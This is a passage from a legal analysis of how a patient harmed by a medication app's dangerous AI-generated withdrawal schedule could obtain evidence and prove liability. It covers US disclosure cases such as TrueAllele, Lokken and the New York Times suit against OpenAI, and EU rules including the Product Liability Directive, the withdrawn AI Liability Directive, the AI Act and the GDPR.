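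His argument is stronger where a failure is rare or new and nobody has measured it. Without an explanation of the mechanism, a court must rely on general evidence, which can favour the defendant. Binkyte and colleagues describe *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which a man challenged the use of a secret risk score, COMPAS, in his sentencing. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed its use, with cautions, although he could not see how the software had weighed his case. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the developer of DNA software to let the defence examine its source code, although Binkyte and colleagues read the case as another in which general expert opinion replaced direct evidence.

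The third example is more encouraging. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), an Indigenous prisoner challenged the psychological tools the prison service used to assess him. He did not prove how the tools produced their scores, or even that they were biased. Canada's Supreme Court still ruled that the service had breached its statutory duty, because it had kept using the tools without checking that they worked for Indigenous people. If a provider offers a reassuring average for all medical questions, the clinic's patient could likewise ask whether anyone measured the rate for people with epilepsy who want to stop their tablets.

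## Getting the evidence: disclosure and preserved records

To prove a defect and trace it to a company, the patient needs much more than her screenshot.

| Evidence | What it could show | Who probably has it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of her conversation | What she asked, what the app answered, and when | Application maker and, for a time, the model provider |
| Model version and settings | Which model wrote the schedule, so that an expert can test the same one | The application maker knows which it used; the modifier and the provider have the models |
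| The app's instructions and leaflets | Whether the maker asked for day-by-day plans or supplied a bad leaflet | Application maker |
| Fine-tuning data | Whether the training examples included fast withdrawals | Modifier |
| Safety tests | Whether anyone tested questions like hers, and how often the answers were dangerous | Each company, for its own stage |
| Incident reports | Whether earlier complaints made the danger foreseeable | Clinic, application maker, provider and sometimes a regulator |

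Some of this evidence will be lost unless somebody acts quickly. Suppose the provider deletes conversations after 30 days. The patient had her seizure eight days after she asked her question, which leaves her 22 days, some of them in hospital, to learn the provider's name and ask it to keep the conversation. If the provider retires the model version that answered her, or the application maker rewrites the app's instructions without saving the old ones, no expert can test the app as she used it.

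### A circular demand

Companies that object to handing over such material tend to make one of two arguments, according to Cen, Ismael and Zheng's review of disputes over AI and older automated systems, *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). The first is that the claimant does not need the material, perhaps because a published description of the system is enough. The second is that the material is a trade secret, or that producing it would expose other users' private data or cost too much.

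Together, these objections can trap a claimant, because she needs the evidence to justify her request for it. If the patient asks for the app's instructions, the application maker may reply that nothing suggests the instructions were at fault, even though the best evidence of a fault would be the instructions themselves. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof".

They list seven things that companies usually have and claimants lack: the model, data, internal documentation, logs, technical expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools for running and testing a model). People argue mostly about the first four, but a claimant who gets some of those can still fail. In Houston, teachers challenged a program that scored them on their pupils' test results. The school district used the scores in deciding whom to dismiss. The teachers' expert saw part of the source code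 but still could not reproduce the scores, because each teacher's score depended on data about all the other teachers.

Cen and colleagues found their cases through a casebook, news reports, their own knowledge and the citations in each ruling, so the collection is good evidence of how these disputes go wrong, but not of how often they do. Their only systematic count concerns a DNA program.

### Source code in the TrueAllele cases

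TrueAllele, a program made by Cybergenetics, calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. Criminal defendants have repeatedly asked for its source code so their experts could look for programming errors. Cen and colleagues identified 24 proceedings in which the parties disputed disclosure of the code, and courts refused to order it in 21. The legal test for scientific evidence made little difference. Twelve of 13 courts refused under the *Frye* test, where courts consider whether experts generally accept a method. Three of four refused under the *Daubert* test, where courts also consider whether anyone can test the method and how often it is wrong.

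In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court threw out an order to produce TrueAllele's code. The court saw no need for the code because a defence declaration had shown a good grasp of the program's method, which patents and articles also described. On that reasoning, an expert who understands a method well has a weaker claim to check whether the program follows it. The court also relied on studies and testimony that came largely from TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and was testifying for the prosecution.

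The New Jersey court that ordered disclosure in *State v. Pickett* noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies, and that Cybergenetics or law enforcement had carried out 35 of the 36 validation studies. Every study was also older than the version of the software at issue. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence read the code, but only at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance, taking notes by hand and accepting automatic liability of $1 million. The court thought these terms would make a meaningful review impossible.

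The defence in *Pickett* could also point to FST, a similar program whose source code a federal court had ordered released in an earlier case. An audit found that FST left out certain weak data, which could overstate the evidence against a defendant. Nobody could have learned this from a description of FST's method. Pickett's lawyers could explain what they were looking for only because another defendant had already got access to a different program.

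The figure of 21 out of 24 probably overstates the difficulty for the clinic's patient. It concerns one program, and later courts relied on earlier rulings, so the 24 judgments were not independent. American criminal defendants also have narrower rights to documents than parties to a civil suit. The patient also has less need for source code, because a language model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, and an expert can learn a great deal by asking the model questions.

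### Replacing one kind of access with another

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can often substitute for another. An expert who can put thousands of questions to a saved copy of the app doesn't need its code to count the dangerous answers. If nobody saved a copy, the expert could instead count from logs of other patients' questions about stopping medication. In the clinic case, though, logs could show that the finished app gave dangerous schedules 5 percent of the time but not how often it would have done so on the original model, because nobody ever ran that combination.

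Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. First, the judge compares what each side has. The request for disclosure fails if the claimant can already prove her case without the material, or if she could not prove it even with everything the company has.

Second, the judge compares the benefit of the request with its risk. Benefit means what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. Risk means what the company might lose, weighted by how likely the loss is. The yardstick is the least access that would let the claimant reproduce the elements of her legal claim, and a request passes if

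(benefit of requested access ÷ risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of minimum access ÷ risk of minimum access)

Suppose the minimum for the patient is putting 10,000 test questions to a saved copy of the app, with a benefit of €100,000 and a risk of €5,000, which gives a benefit-to-risk ratio of 20. If she asks for all the modifier's fine-tuning data, with a benefit of €400,000 and a risk of €80,000, the ratio is 5 and the request fails. If she asks only for the training examples that mention anti-seizure drugs, with a benefit of €40,000 and a risk of €1,000, the ratio is 40 and the request passes.

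Third, the company may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing or a review by a neutral expert. It must serve the claimant's purpose equally well and not lower the ratio. A company that cares about secrecy above all can instead let the court draw an unfavourable inference.

The test favors narrow requests, and a company can't defeat it merely by saying that something is confidential. Its weak point is the numbers, because the cost of equivalent access is a poor measure of usefulness. A dataset can be very expensive to recreate and still prove nothing. Each side will also produce estimates that suit it. The first step may reintroduce the circularity, because a judge can hardly know whether the company's files would prove the claim without seeing them. It would be safer to ask whether files of that kind could prove it.

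### When the company says a person decided

A deployer may object that its software is irrelevant because a human made the decision. UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, has taken this position in a class action over nH Predict, a program it uses in deciding how much care patients get after a hospital stay. The company says the program is only a guide. The plaintiffs allege that it replaced doctors, although their insurance documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". They also allege that managers wanted nursing-home stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted, and disciplined employees who deviated.

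The plaintiffs estimate from successful appeals that the program's error rate is about 90 percent. But only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal, so outsiders can't tell how often the program was wrong in the other cases. UnitedHealth's records could show this.

In August 2025 UnitedHealth asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota to limit the first stage of discovery to whether the nH Predict program had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc.* (2025). Her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how the program works, what its developers wanted it to do, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions, along with its internal AI Review Board's documents on the program. She held that UnitedHealth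 could argue later about whether nH Predict really made the decisions, but could not withhold the names of the people who built it on that ground.

She did not order UnitedHealth to produce the program's data, rules, source code or medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. Someone who claims that a promise about who decides was broken has little need for them. The clinic's patient has a better argument for seeing the app's instructions and tests, because she alleges a defective design. If the clinic replies that a nurse was always there to check the answers, the patient can ask how often a nurse changed one. *Lokken* is still in its pre-trial stage, and the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), from August, opposes UnitedHealth's attempt to add another defence.

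The same objection succeeded in *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024). Visa officers used a spreadsheet tool called Chinook, and the Federal Court accepted that the tool only organised information for them. The court therefore saw no need for the spreadsheets or the officers' working notes. The spreadsheets no longer existed anyway, because officials deleted them every day.

### The New York Times and OpenAI's logs

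The most extensive dispute over a model provider's records arose in copyright litigation. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other publishers followed. The publishers wanted to find out which of their articles OpenAI had used for training and how often ChatGPT repeated them to users.

OpenAI let the publishers search its training data on two virtual machines in a tightly controlled setting. In November 2024, after more than 150 hours of work, the publishers lost their programs and search results on one of the machines. They said that OpenAI engineers had erased the data. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, OpenAI says that a change the Times had requested to the machine wiped the folder structure on a temporary drive, which the Times was using incorrectly. It says that the Times only had to run its searches again.

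Users' conversations were harder to recover, because OpenAI kept deleting some of them after the suit began. On 13 May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted themselves. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The two sides later agreed to end the general duty to preserve logs from 26 September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

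The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations and agreed to start with 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. OpenAI then resisted producing those as well, arguing in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that disclosure on this scale violated the rule that discovery must be proportionate. It offered instead to search the conversations itself and hand over only those that involved the publishers, but Wang rejected this (ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026, finding that she had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the logs (MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets*, 2026).

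Even then, the first version the publishers received contained more than 19 billion redactions, and Wang called it unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version in January. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against repeating protected text, and postponed a decision on sanctions (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)). She also found that OpenAI's witness was insufficiently prepared for his deposition, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

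In July the News Plaintiffs (2026) filed a full motion for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its logs, although it had already searched them. They also allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, and that deletions continued after the May 2025 order. They want the judge to treat it as established that the logs would have shown systematic copying. Much of the support for these allegations is blacked out in the public version of the motion. OpenAI's own timeline of the case runs to 30 October 2026 and lists no ruling on the motion.

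Both sides asked for summary judgment on 4 September. By then OpenAI was using the sample in its own defence, because it had counted only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations (PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* (2026)). The reliability of that count depends on the sample, and the publishers say that OpenAI replaced more than a million of the selected conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. They argue that the sample now contains too few chats in which ChatGPT looked up news online.

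The patient needs far less than this, but the publishers say getting it took at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings, which she could never afford. She also has a problem the publishers did not, because her clinic's app would probably reach the model through an API, the interface that lets other companies build on it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the 20 million conversations did not include API customers, and the News Plaintiffs allege that OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs. If her provider does the same, she will have to rely on any logs the app maker kept.

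Privacy is a poor reason to withhold her own conversation from her. Disclosing other patients' questions about epilepsy raises a much stronger privacy concern, but removing the patients' names can address it, as long as the redaction tool keeps the drug names and doses.

### Disclosure under the Product Liability Directive

In the EU, Article 9 of the revised Product Liability Directive gives claimants a right to disclosure that was weak or missing in many member states. Once the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The law firm CMS notes that the court must limit disclosure to what is "necessary and proportionate", and that a company can't withhold relevant information just because it is confidential. The court can protect trade secrets by, for example, restricting who may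 read a document.

A recital adds that a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying evidence it already has. The patient could therefore ask for a table of the app's answers about anti-seizure drugs instead of raw logs. Article 9 also lets a defendant seek evidence from the claimant, so the application maker would surely ask for her medical records, and perhaps her conversations with other chatbots.

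The directive does not define "plausible", but the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted the same word in the directive on damages for breaches of competition law, in a case about Meliá Hotels. Noerr's *ECJ on disclosure of evidence in antitrust damages cases* describes the threshold as lower than ordinary proof but more than a formality. The claimant must offer the facts and evidence reasonably available to her. Her request must be specific, and "fishing expeditions" remain inadmissible.

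If courts read Article 9 the same way, that would partly break the circle that Cen and colleagues describe. The patient would need only what she can reasonably obtain, such as her screenshot, her hospital records and a neurologist's opinion on the schedule. But no authority has found anything wrong with the medication app, whereas the request in the hotel case rested on a European Commission decision that had already found an infringement, as Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies the Standard for Accessing Evidence in Competition Damages Cases* (2026) explains.

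Article 9 applies only to defendants. The competition directive also lets courts order disclosure from third parties, so the EU's legislators had a model for a wider rule but did not use it. If the patient sues only the application maker, she cannot use Article 9 to get the modifier's or the provider's own files. She can add both as defendants, since each may be liable as the maker of a component. But in most member states a losing party pays at least part of the winner's costs, so it is risky to sue a company just to see its documents.

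National law may fill part of the gap, since Article 9 leaves national rules on pre-trial disclosure in place. Section 142 of the German Code of Civil Procedure allows courts to order third parties to produce documents, and Article 145 of the French code allows judges to order evidence-gathering before a lawsuit begins. A defendant that disobeys a disclosure order risks a presumption that its product was defective, but a company outside the case does not.

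### Discovery in the United States

An American claimant usually has to write her complaint without any right to the defendant's documents, and the court will dismiss it if it doesn't state a plausible claim. If the complaint survives, her rights to evidence are much broader than in Europe. Under Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which Elkins applied in *Lokken*, she can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. In judging proportionality, courts consider each side's resources and access to the information, and both factors favour the patient. She can also send the company written questions and make its representatives testify under oath.

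Under Rule 45, she can serve a *subpoena*, a binding demand for documents or testimony, on a company she has not sued, such as the model provider. Courts protect these non-parties more than defendants, and must cancel or change a subpoena that imposes an undue burden.

Litigation over MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, shows how non-parties may resist disclosure. The state's auditor reviewed more than 22,000 of the system's fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent involved no actual fraud. In a suit against officials and the contractors that built the system, the state's unemployment agency, which was not a party, received subpoenas for claimants' records. It proposed to open each record screen by screen, print every page and scan the printouts, although the defendants' lawyers said a single database query would be enough. The agency estimated that checking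 contractors' emails for privileged material would cost $1.5 million. The court did not accept cost as a reason to withhold the emails, but several of the mailboxes no longer existed, and some had disappeared after the agency had been ordered to keep them.

A long supply chain gives companies another way to avoid producing evidence. The plaintiffs in the Workday case wanted data on who had applied for jobs, how the software scored them and who advanced. Workday replied that the data belonged to the employers. When subpoenaed, the employers sent the plaintiffs back to Workday, whose servers held the data. The clinic's patient could face the same problem if the provider says her conversation belongs to its customer and the customer says the provider stores it. Bringing both before the judge at the same time would help her.

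The Workday plaintiffs also asked for evaluations of whether the software was biased. Workday answered that its tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no such data existed, and the court accepted this. Yet Workday's fact sheet referred to statistical testing for bias. Cen and colleagues fear that such rulings reward companies for not testing, since a company that hasn't tested has no results to disclose.

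A European patient can also use American discovery. Section 1782 of title 28 of the United States Code allows a federal court to order a company in its district to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The Supreme Court held in *Intel v. AMD* (2004) that the foreign case need not have started, as long as the applicant reasonably contemplates it. If the model provider is in California, this may get her documents that Article 9 does not cover. The court can still refuse, and she would have to pay lawyers in two countries.

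### Rules that create records

None of these procedures can produce a record that nobody made. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), disabled people in Idaho challenged a program that had cut their care budgets. The court gave them full access to the program's data and formulas, but when they asked for tests of its accuracy and bias, the state had never done any.

The EU's AI Act contains the main duties to keep logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. Under Articles 19 and 26, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The medication app would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which is a realistic possibility for software that writes dosing schedules. The existing rules on medical devices would then also require its maker to report serious incidents and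 keep technical documentation for at least ten years, but not to keep every conversation.

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to give the companies that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The patient has no right to these documents under Article 53, but once the application maker has them, she can ask for them under Article 9 of the liability directive. They could help show which company was careless. A warning that the model gave unreliable dosing advice would suggest it was the application maker, while the lack of one would suggest it was the provider.

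Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain decisions about them and the main elements of those decisions. It applies only when a deployer uses a listed high-risk system, such as one for hiring or credit scoring, to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. It is therefore of little use to the patient, who made the decision herself after reading the app's advice.

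Data-protection law helps her more. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles her to a copy of her personal data, normally within a month, including what she typed into the app and the app's replies. In *FT v DW* (2023), a patient wanted his dental records so that he could sue his dentist. The Court of Justice held that the first copy had to be free and that he need not give a reason. Article 18 lets her require an organisation to keep data it would otherwise delete if she needs it for a legal claim. Sending the clinic and the application maker a letter citing both articles is probably the best thing she could do in the first week.

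The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the court or the data-protection authority, which then weighs the two sides' interests. The patient faces the same objection as under Article 86. But the judgment helps her on trade secrets, because it prevents national law from automatically denying access whenever a company claims one.

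### Disclosure rights before record-keeping duties

The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including logging, but not the liability directive.

| Rule | Starting date | Postponed in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to personal data (GDPR) | May 2018 | No |
| Documentation of general-purpose models (AI Act, Article 53) | August 2025; August 2027 for older models | No |
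| Explanation of decisions (AI Act, Article 86) | August 2026 | Not directly, but it depends on the postponed high-risk rules |
| Disclosure in product liability claims (Article 9) | Products launched from 9 December 2026 | No |
| Logs for listed high-risk uses (AI Act) | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from August 2026 |
| Logs for high-risk products such as medical devices (AI Act) | 2 August 2028 | Yes, from August 2027 |

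Claimants will have a right to evidence almost a year before the AI Act requires anyone to create it for listed uses, and almost 20 months before it does so for medical devices. An application maker that deletes conversations after a week could truthfully tell the court that it has nothing to disclose. It could even cite the GDPR, which bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it.

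American law deals with this partly through a duty to preserve evidence once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. The publishers accuse OpenAI of breaching that duty. Many continental European systems have no such general duty before a case begins. There, the clinic's contract could require the application maker to keep conversations, instructions and model versions for a fixed time.

Companies would have to keep logs for longer than the AI Act's minimum. The patient has three years to sue under the liability directive, but even after 2028 a company could lawfully delete the log of her conversation after six months.

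## Who bears the burden of proof: the EU liability directives and their rivals

If the application maker has deleted the log of the patient's conversation, nobody may ever find out why its app wrote a six-day schedule. The patient then loses, because she carries the burden of proof. The two directives that the European Commission proposed in September 2022 would both have moved part of that burden to companies through *rebuttable presumptions*, under which a court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it.

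### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024), which the Commission later withdrew, covered fault-based claims and left each country to define fault and damage. In this version, which Commission staff updated to match the final AI Act, Article 3 gives claimants a right to evidence and Article 4 gives them a presumed causal link.

Article 3 covered only high-risk AI systems. The patient would first have asked the system's provider or deployer for the evidence. If it refused, and she had enough facts to make a claim plausible, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before she sued anyone, which would have helped her work out whom to sue. Once she had sued, she could also have obtained evidence from a provider or deployer that was not a defendant, if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get it from the defendant. If a defendant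 disobeyed a disclosure order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

The Product Liability Directive gives her no such right against companies outside the case. The withdrawn text would also have let courts order companies to preserve evidence, but only at the request of someone who had already sued. If the provider deletes conversations after 30 days, the evidence may be gone by then.

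Under Article 4, a court would have presumed the link between a company's fault and the AI system's output if three conditions were met. Suppose the application maker never tested how its app answers questions about stopping medication. The patient would have had to prove that this failure breached a duty directly intended to protect against her kind of injury, and that the schedule gave rise to her seizure. The court would have had to find it "reasonably likely" that the breach influenced the schedule. It would then have presumed only that the missing tests led to the schedule, which is the most technical link in her causal chain.

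The phrase "reasonably likely" could have mattered a great deal to the suppliers. On one way of dividing the clinic's dangerous schedules, the fine-tuning accounted for 30 percent of them, too few to make the modifier liable under the more-likely-than-not rule. But a judge might well call a 30 percent chance reasonably likely. The modifier would then have had to rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its carelessness could not have caused the answer, which is very hard when the fine-tuning and the app's instructions interact.

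Under the proposal, the presumption applied to providers of high-risk systems only if they had broken AI Act requirements on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and security, or corrective action. It did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get the evidence and expertise to prove the link herself, which gave companies a reason to keep good records and share them. For other systems, the presumption applied only if the court considered the link excessively difficult to prove.

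General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly. The articles never mention them, although the AI Act had gained a chapter on them by the time of the update. Under that Act, a model becomes part of an AI system only when someone adds an interface or other components. The Act's definition of "provider" includes companies that develop models, so a court could perhaps have ordered one to disclose what it knew about a high-risk app. The presumption would have been harder to use against a model provider, because its duties under the AI Act are largely about documentation, and the directive's recitals say that failing to file required documents would not trigger the presumption in an injury claim. The patient would have had to rely on the ordinary national duty of care.

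She also faced recital 15, which excludes damage from a human's own assessment and action where the AI system "only provided information or advice". Read literally, that describes her case, because the app advised her and she took the tablets. Her lawyer could answer that the recital excludes such cases because the AI output does not come between the human fault and the damage, as when a doctor reads an AI system's suggestion and then makes a careless decision. In her case, the careless act was the company's, and the schedule came between that act and her seizure. A recital also can't override an article. But the defendants would have opened with recital 15, and a court could have agreed with them.

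### Why the Commission withdrew it

On 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its work programme for that year because it foresaw no agreement. It left open whether it would propose something else. It formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025, three years after making it. By then, neither the Parliament nor the Council, where national governments sit, had adopted a position on it.

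Commissioner Jozef Síkela gave a fuller explanation when the Parliament debated AI on 22 October 2026. He said that the Commission had supported the directive but met "a big reluctance by the Council", according to Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*. He added that the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the withdrawal was also part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. The Dutch Green MEP Kim van Sparrentak blames American pressure and told the Commission to stop scrapping rules to please President Trump. Her explanation is compatible with the Commission's, but the Council's reluctance alone could have stopped the proposal.

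### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but requires courts to presume a defect or a causal link in five situations.

| Trigger | What the court presumes | How the company can answer |
|---|---|---|
| The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect | Prove by other means that the product was safe |
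| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | Show that it complied, or that the rule guards against a different risk |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | Show that something else, such as misuse, explains the failure |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | Show that something else caused the damage |
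| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both | Contest the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

If the application maker still has its old instructions but refuses to disclose them, the court must presume that the app was defective. But a company that deleted everything early enough has not refused to disclose anything, so on this point it is better off than one that kept its files and hid them.

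**Broken safety rules.** Until August 2028, the patient would have to rely on the existing rules on medical devices, because the Digital Omnibus has postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements for those devices until then. If the application maker sold software that writes dosing schedules without the assessment the existing rules require, she could argue that those rules are meant to prevent the harm she suffered.

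The directive presumes that a product is defective if the claimant proves that an **obvious malfunction** caused her damage. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An app that produces a fluent, well-formatted but wrong withdrawal schedule seems to a patient to be working normally, though a neurologist would spot the error at once. The directive does not say to whom a malfunction must be obvious.

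**Typical damage** is her best trigger. If the defect is that the app tells people to stop anti-seizure drugs too fast, a seizure two days after the last tablet is highly typical of it. But the defect must first have "been established", and it isn't clear whether a presumed defect is enough. If it is, a maker that hides its instructions could face presumptions of both defect and causation, and have to prove that the seizure had some other cause.

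A claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty. The recitals name machine learning as a complex technology and give the example of a causal link that she could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. Missing logs might count too, because the article mentions technical complexity with the words "in particular", which leaves room for other causes of difficulty.

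To use the presumption in Article 10(4), a claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is *likely*, a word the directive does not define. In Germany, where a judge must normally be personally convinced, any ordinary meaning of "likely" lowers the standard. In Ireland, the normal standard is already more likely than not, or above 50 percent, so the presumption helps a claimant only if "likely" sets a lower standard than that. National courts will probably differ until the Court of Justice decides what the word means.

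The directive also does not specify how strong the rebuttal must be. In Germany, section 292 of the Code of Civil Procedure requires the party fighting a statutory presumption to prove the opposite, and raising doubts is not enough. An application maker there could not defeat a presumed causal link just by citing the 41 percent relapse rate, but it could do so with the patient's own messages if they showed that she had stopped her tablets before she opened the app.

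### The start on 9 December 2026

The presumptions in Article 10 apply only to products launched on or after 9 December 2026, whatever the date of the injury. The 1985 directive, which still governs older products, has no such presumptions.

If the app reached the market in February 2027 but runs on a model version from early 2026, the patient can use Article 10 against the app maker. The model provider, however, will argue that its model is a separate product and falls under the old law. That argument is weaker if the provider has since changed the model substantially, but the patient might need the provider's records to show that.

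Member states must also turn the directive into national law by 9 December, and Austria will almost certainly be late. The consultation on its bill ended on 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not sent the bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*. Germany's cabinet had approved its bill about a year earlier.

Late transposition can defeat a claimant's case. Since *Faccini Dori* (1994), the Court of Justice has held that a person cannot rely on an untransposed directive against a private company. National courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but Austria's Product Liability Act defines a product as a movable *physical* thing, which is hard to read as covering a cloud app. Unless the eventual Austrian law applies retroactively from 9 December, a patient injured by an app launched between that date and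 the law's entry into force might have to sue Austria. *Francovich* (1991) allows such claims for losses caused by a state's failure to transpose a directive. She would have to show what she would have recovered from the company, so she would still have to argue the whole product case, but against a defendant that never had the evidence.

### The clinic case under three sets of rules

The table applies if the patient lives in a country that has transposed the directive and the app is new enough to fall under it.

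| | Ordinary fault | Withdrawn proposal | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendants | Any of the four organisations | Any of the four organisations | The three companies, and the clinic mainly if it put its name on the app |
| Court-ordered evidence | Depends on national law | From providers and deployers, if the app is high-risk | From defendants |
| Carelessness | She proves it | She proves it, unless a defendant disobeys a disclosure order | Irrelevant |
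| Defect | Not a separate element | Not a separate element | She proves it or triggers a presumption |
| From the company's mistake to the schedule | She proves it | Presumed, if the conditions are met | Largely part of proving the defect |
| From the schedule to the seizure | She proves it | She proves it | Presumed, if the seizure is typical of the defect |
| Where she is most likely to fail | Carelessness | Recital 15, then carelessness | The claim against the model provider |

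Under ordinary fault rules, her claim would probably fail before the court reached causation. She would have to show that the application maker fell short of what a careful company would do, and any tests that could show this are in the maker's files. Some countries already soften this rule. In the *chicken pest* case of 1968, over a contaminated vaccine that killed a farmer's hens, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a manufacturer must disprove fault once a customer has shown that a defect caused the damage. German law also presumes a treatment error when a risk that the clinic could fully control injures a patient. Her lawyer would argue that offering the app was part of her treatment, and the clinic would deny it.

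The withdrawn proposal would have helped her only in some circumstances. If the app counted as high-risk, she could have obtained its test records and used them to prove carelessness, and the court might then have presumed that the carelessness produced the schedule. If it did not, the proposal would have given her no right to evidence, leaving her no way to prove the fault on which the presumption of causation depended. In either case, she would first have had to show that recital 15 did not exclude her claim. The proposal also applied only to damage that occurred after the deadline for member states to transpose it, two years after it entered into force. Even if the EU had adopted it in mid-2025, it would not have covered an injury in 2026.

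Under the directive now in force, she has a good claim against the application maker. The evidence she can gather herself should make the claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. If the maker refuses, the court presumes a defect. If it complies, she gets the instructions and tests, and Article 10 can help with anything they don't explain.

A claim against the model provider is harder to win, because the claimant must also show that the provider's component made the finished app defective. Article 10 creates presumptions about a defect and about the link between a defect and the damage, but it does not mention the link between a defective component and the finished product. A generous court might treat the whole chain as one causal link, but a strict one would make her prove that the model, and not the fine-tuning or the app, was responsible for the schedule. She needs this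 claim only if the application maker can't pay.

The directive helps her very little against the clinic. A clinic that used the app under the maker's name is at most a distributor, so she has to rely on ordinary fault liability.

### Whether the burden should move

The UN's Working Group on business and human rights wants states to shift the burden of proof to companies and public authorities. The usual argument is that a claimant cannot see what caused an AI system's output, that the defendant can easily show it, and that valid claims fail if the burden stays with the claimant. Each of these points can be disputed.

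A patient with a screenshot cannot see what caused the harm, and neither can some defendants. The clinic has never seen the app's instructions, the application maker has never seen the fine-tuning data, and the provider may not know why its own model favours fast withdrawals. If a court shifts the burden of proof to a defendant who knows as little as the claimant, the defendant loses because it was in the supply chain. This amounts to strict liability, though no one decided to impose it. The argument for shifting the burden is therefore strongest against companies that hold the relevant records or chose not to keep them, and weak against the clinic.

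A company that has its own model or app can often test it for the cost of computing time and a week of an expert's work. Proving that its stage did *not* contribute is much more expensive, because that also requires the other companies' components. A 20-person startup that did the fine-tuning may have no right to them. But the companies have contracts with each other, and shifting the burden of proof to them would give them a reason to write access to evidence into those contracts. The patient has no contract with most of these companies and no way to get one.

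Valid claims do fail without a lighter burden of proof, but a lighter burden also lets invalid claims succeed. Suppose 100 people have seizures because of the app, another 100 have seizures that would have happened anyway, and all 200 sue. If 20 of the valid claims and none of the invalid ones succeed under the ordinary burden, courts make 80 mistakes. If the companies carry the burden instead, and defeat 70 of the invalid claims and five of the valid ones, courts make 35 mistakes. Now suppose only 10 of the claims are valid and 100 are not. At the same rates, the ordinary burden produces eight mistakes and the shifted burden about 30. So a presumption makes sense where a good share of the claims it applies to are valid. The word "likely" in Article 10(4) serves to filter out weak claims, which is another reason its meaning matters.

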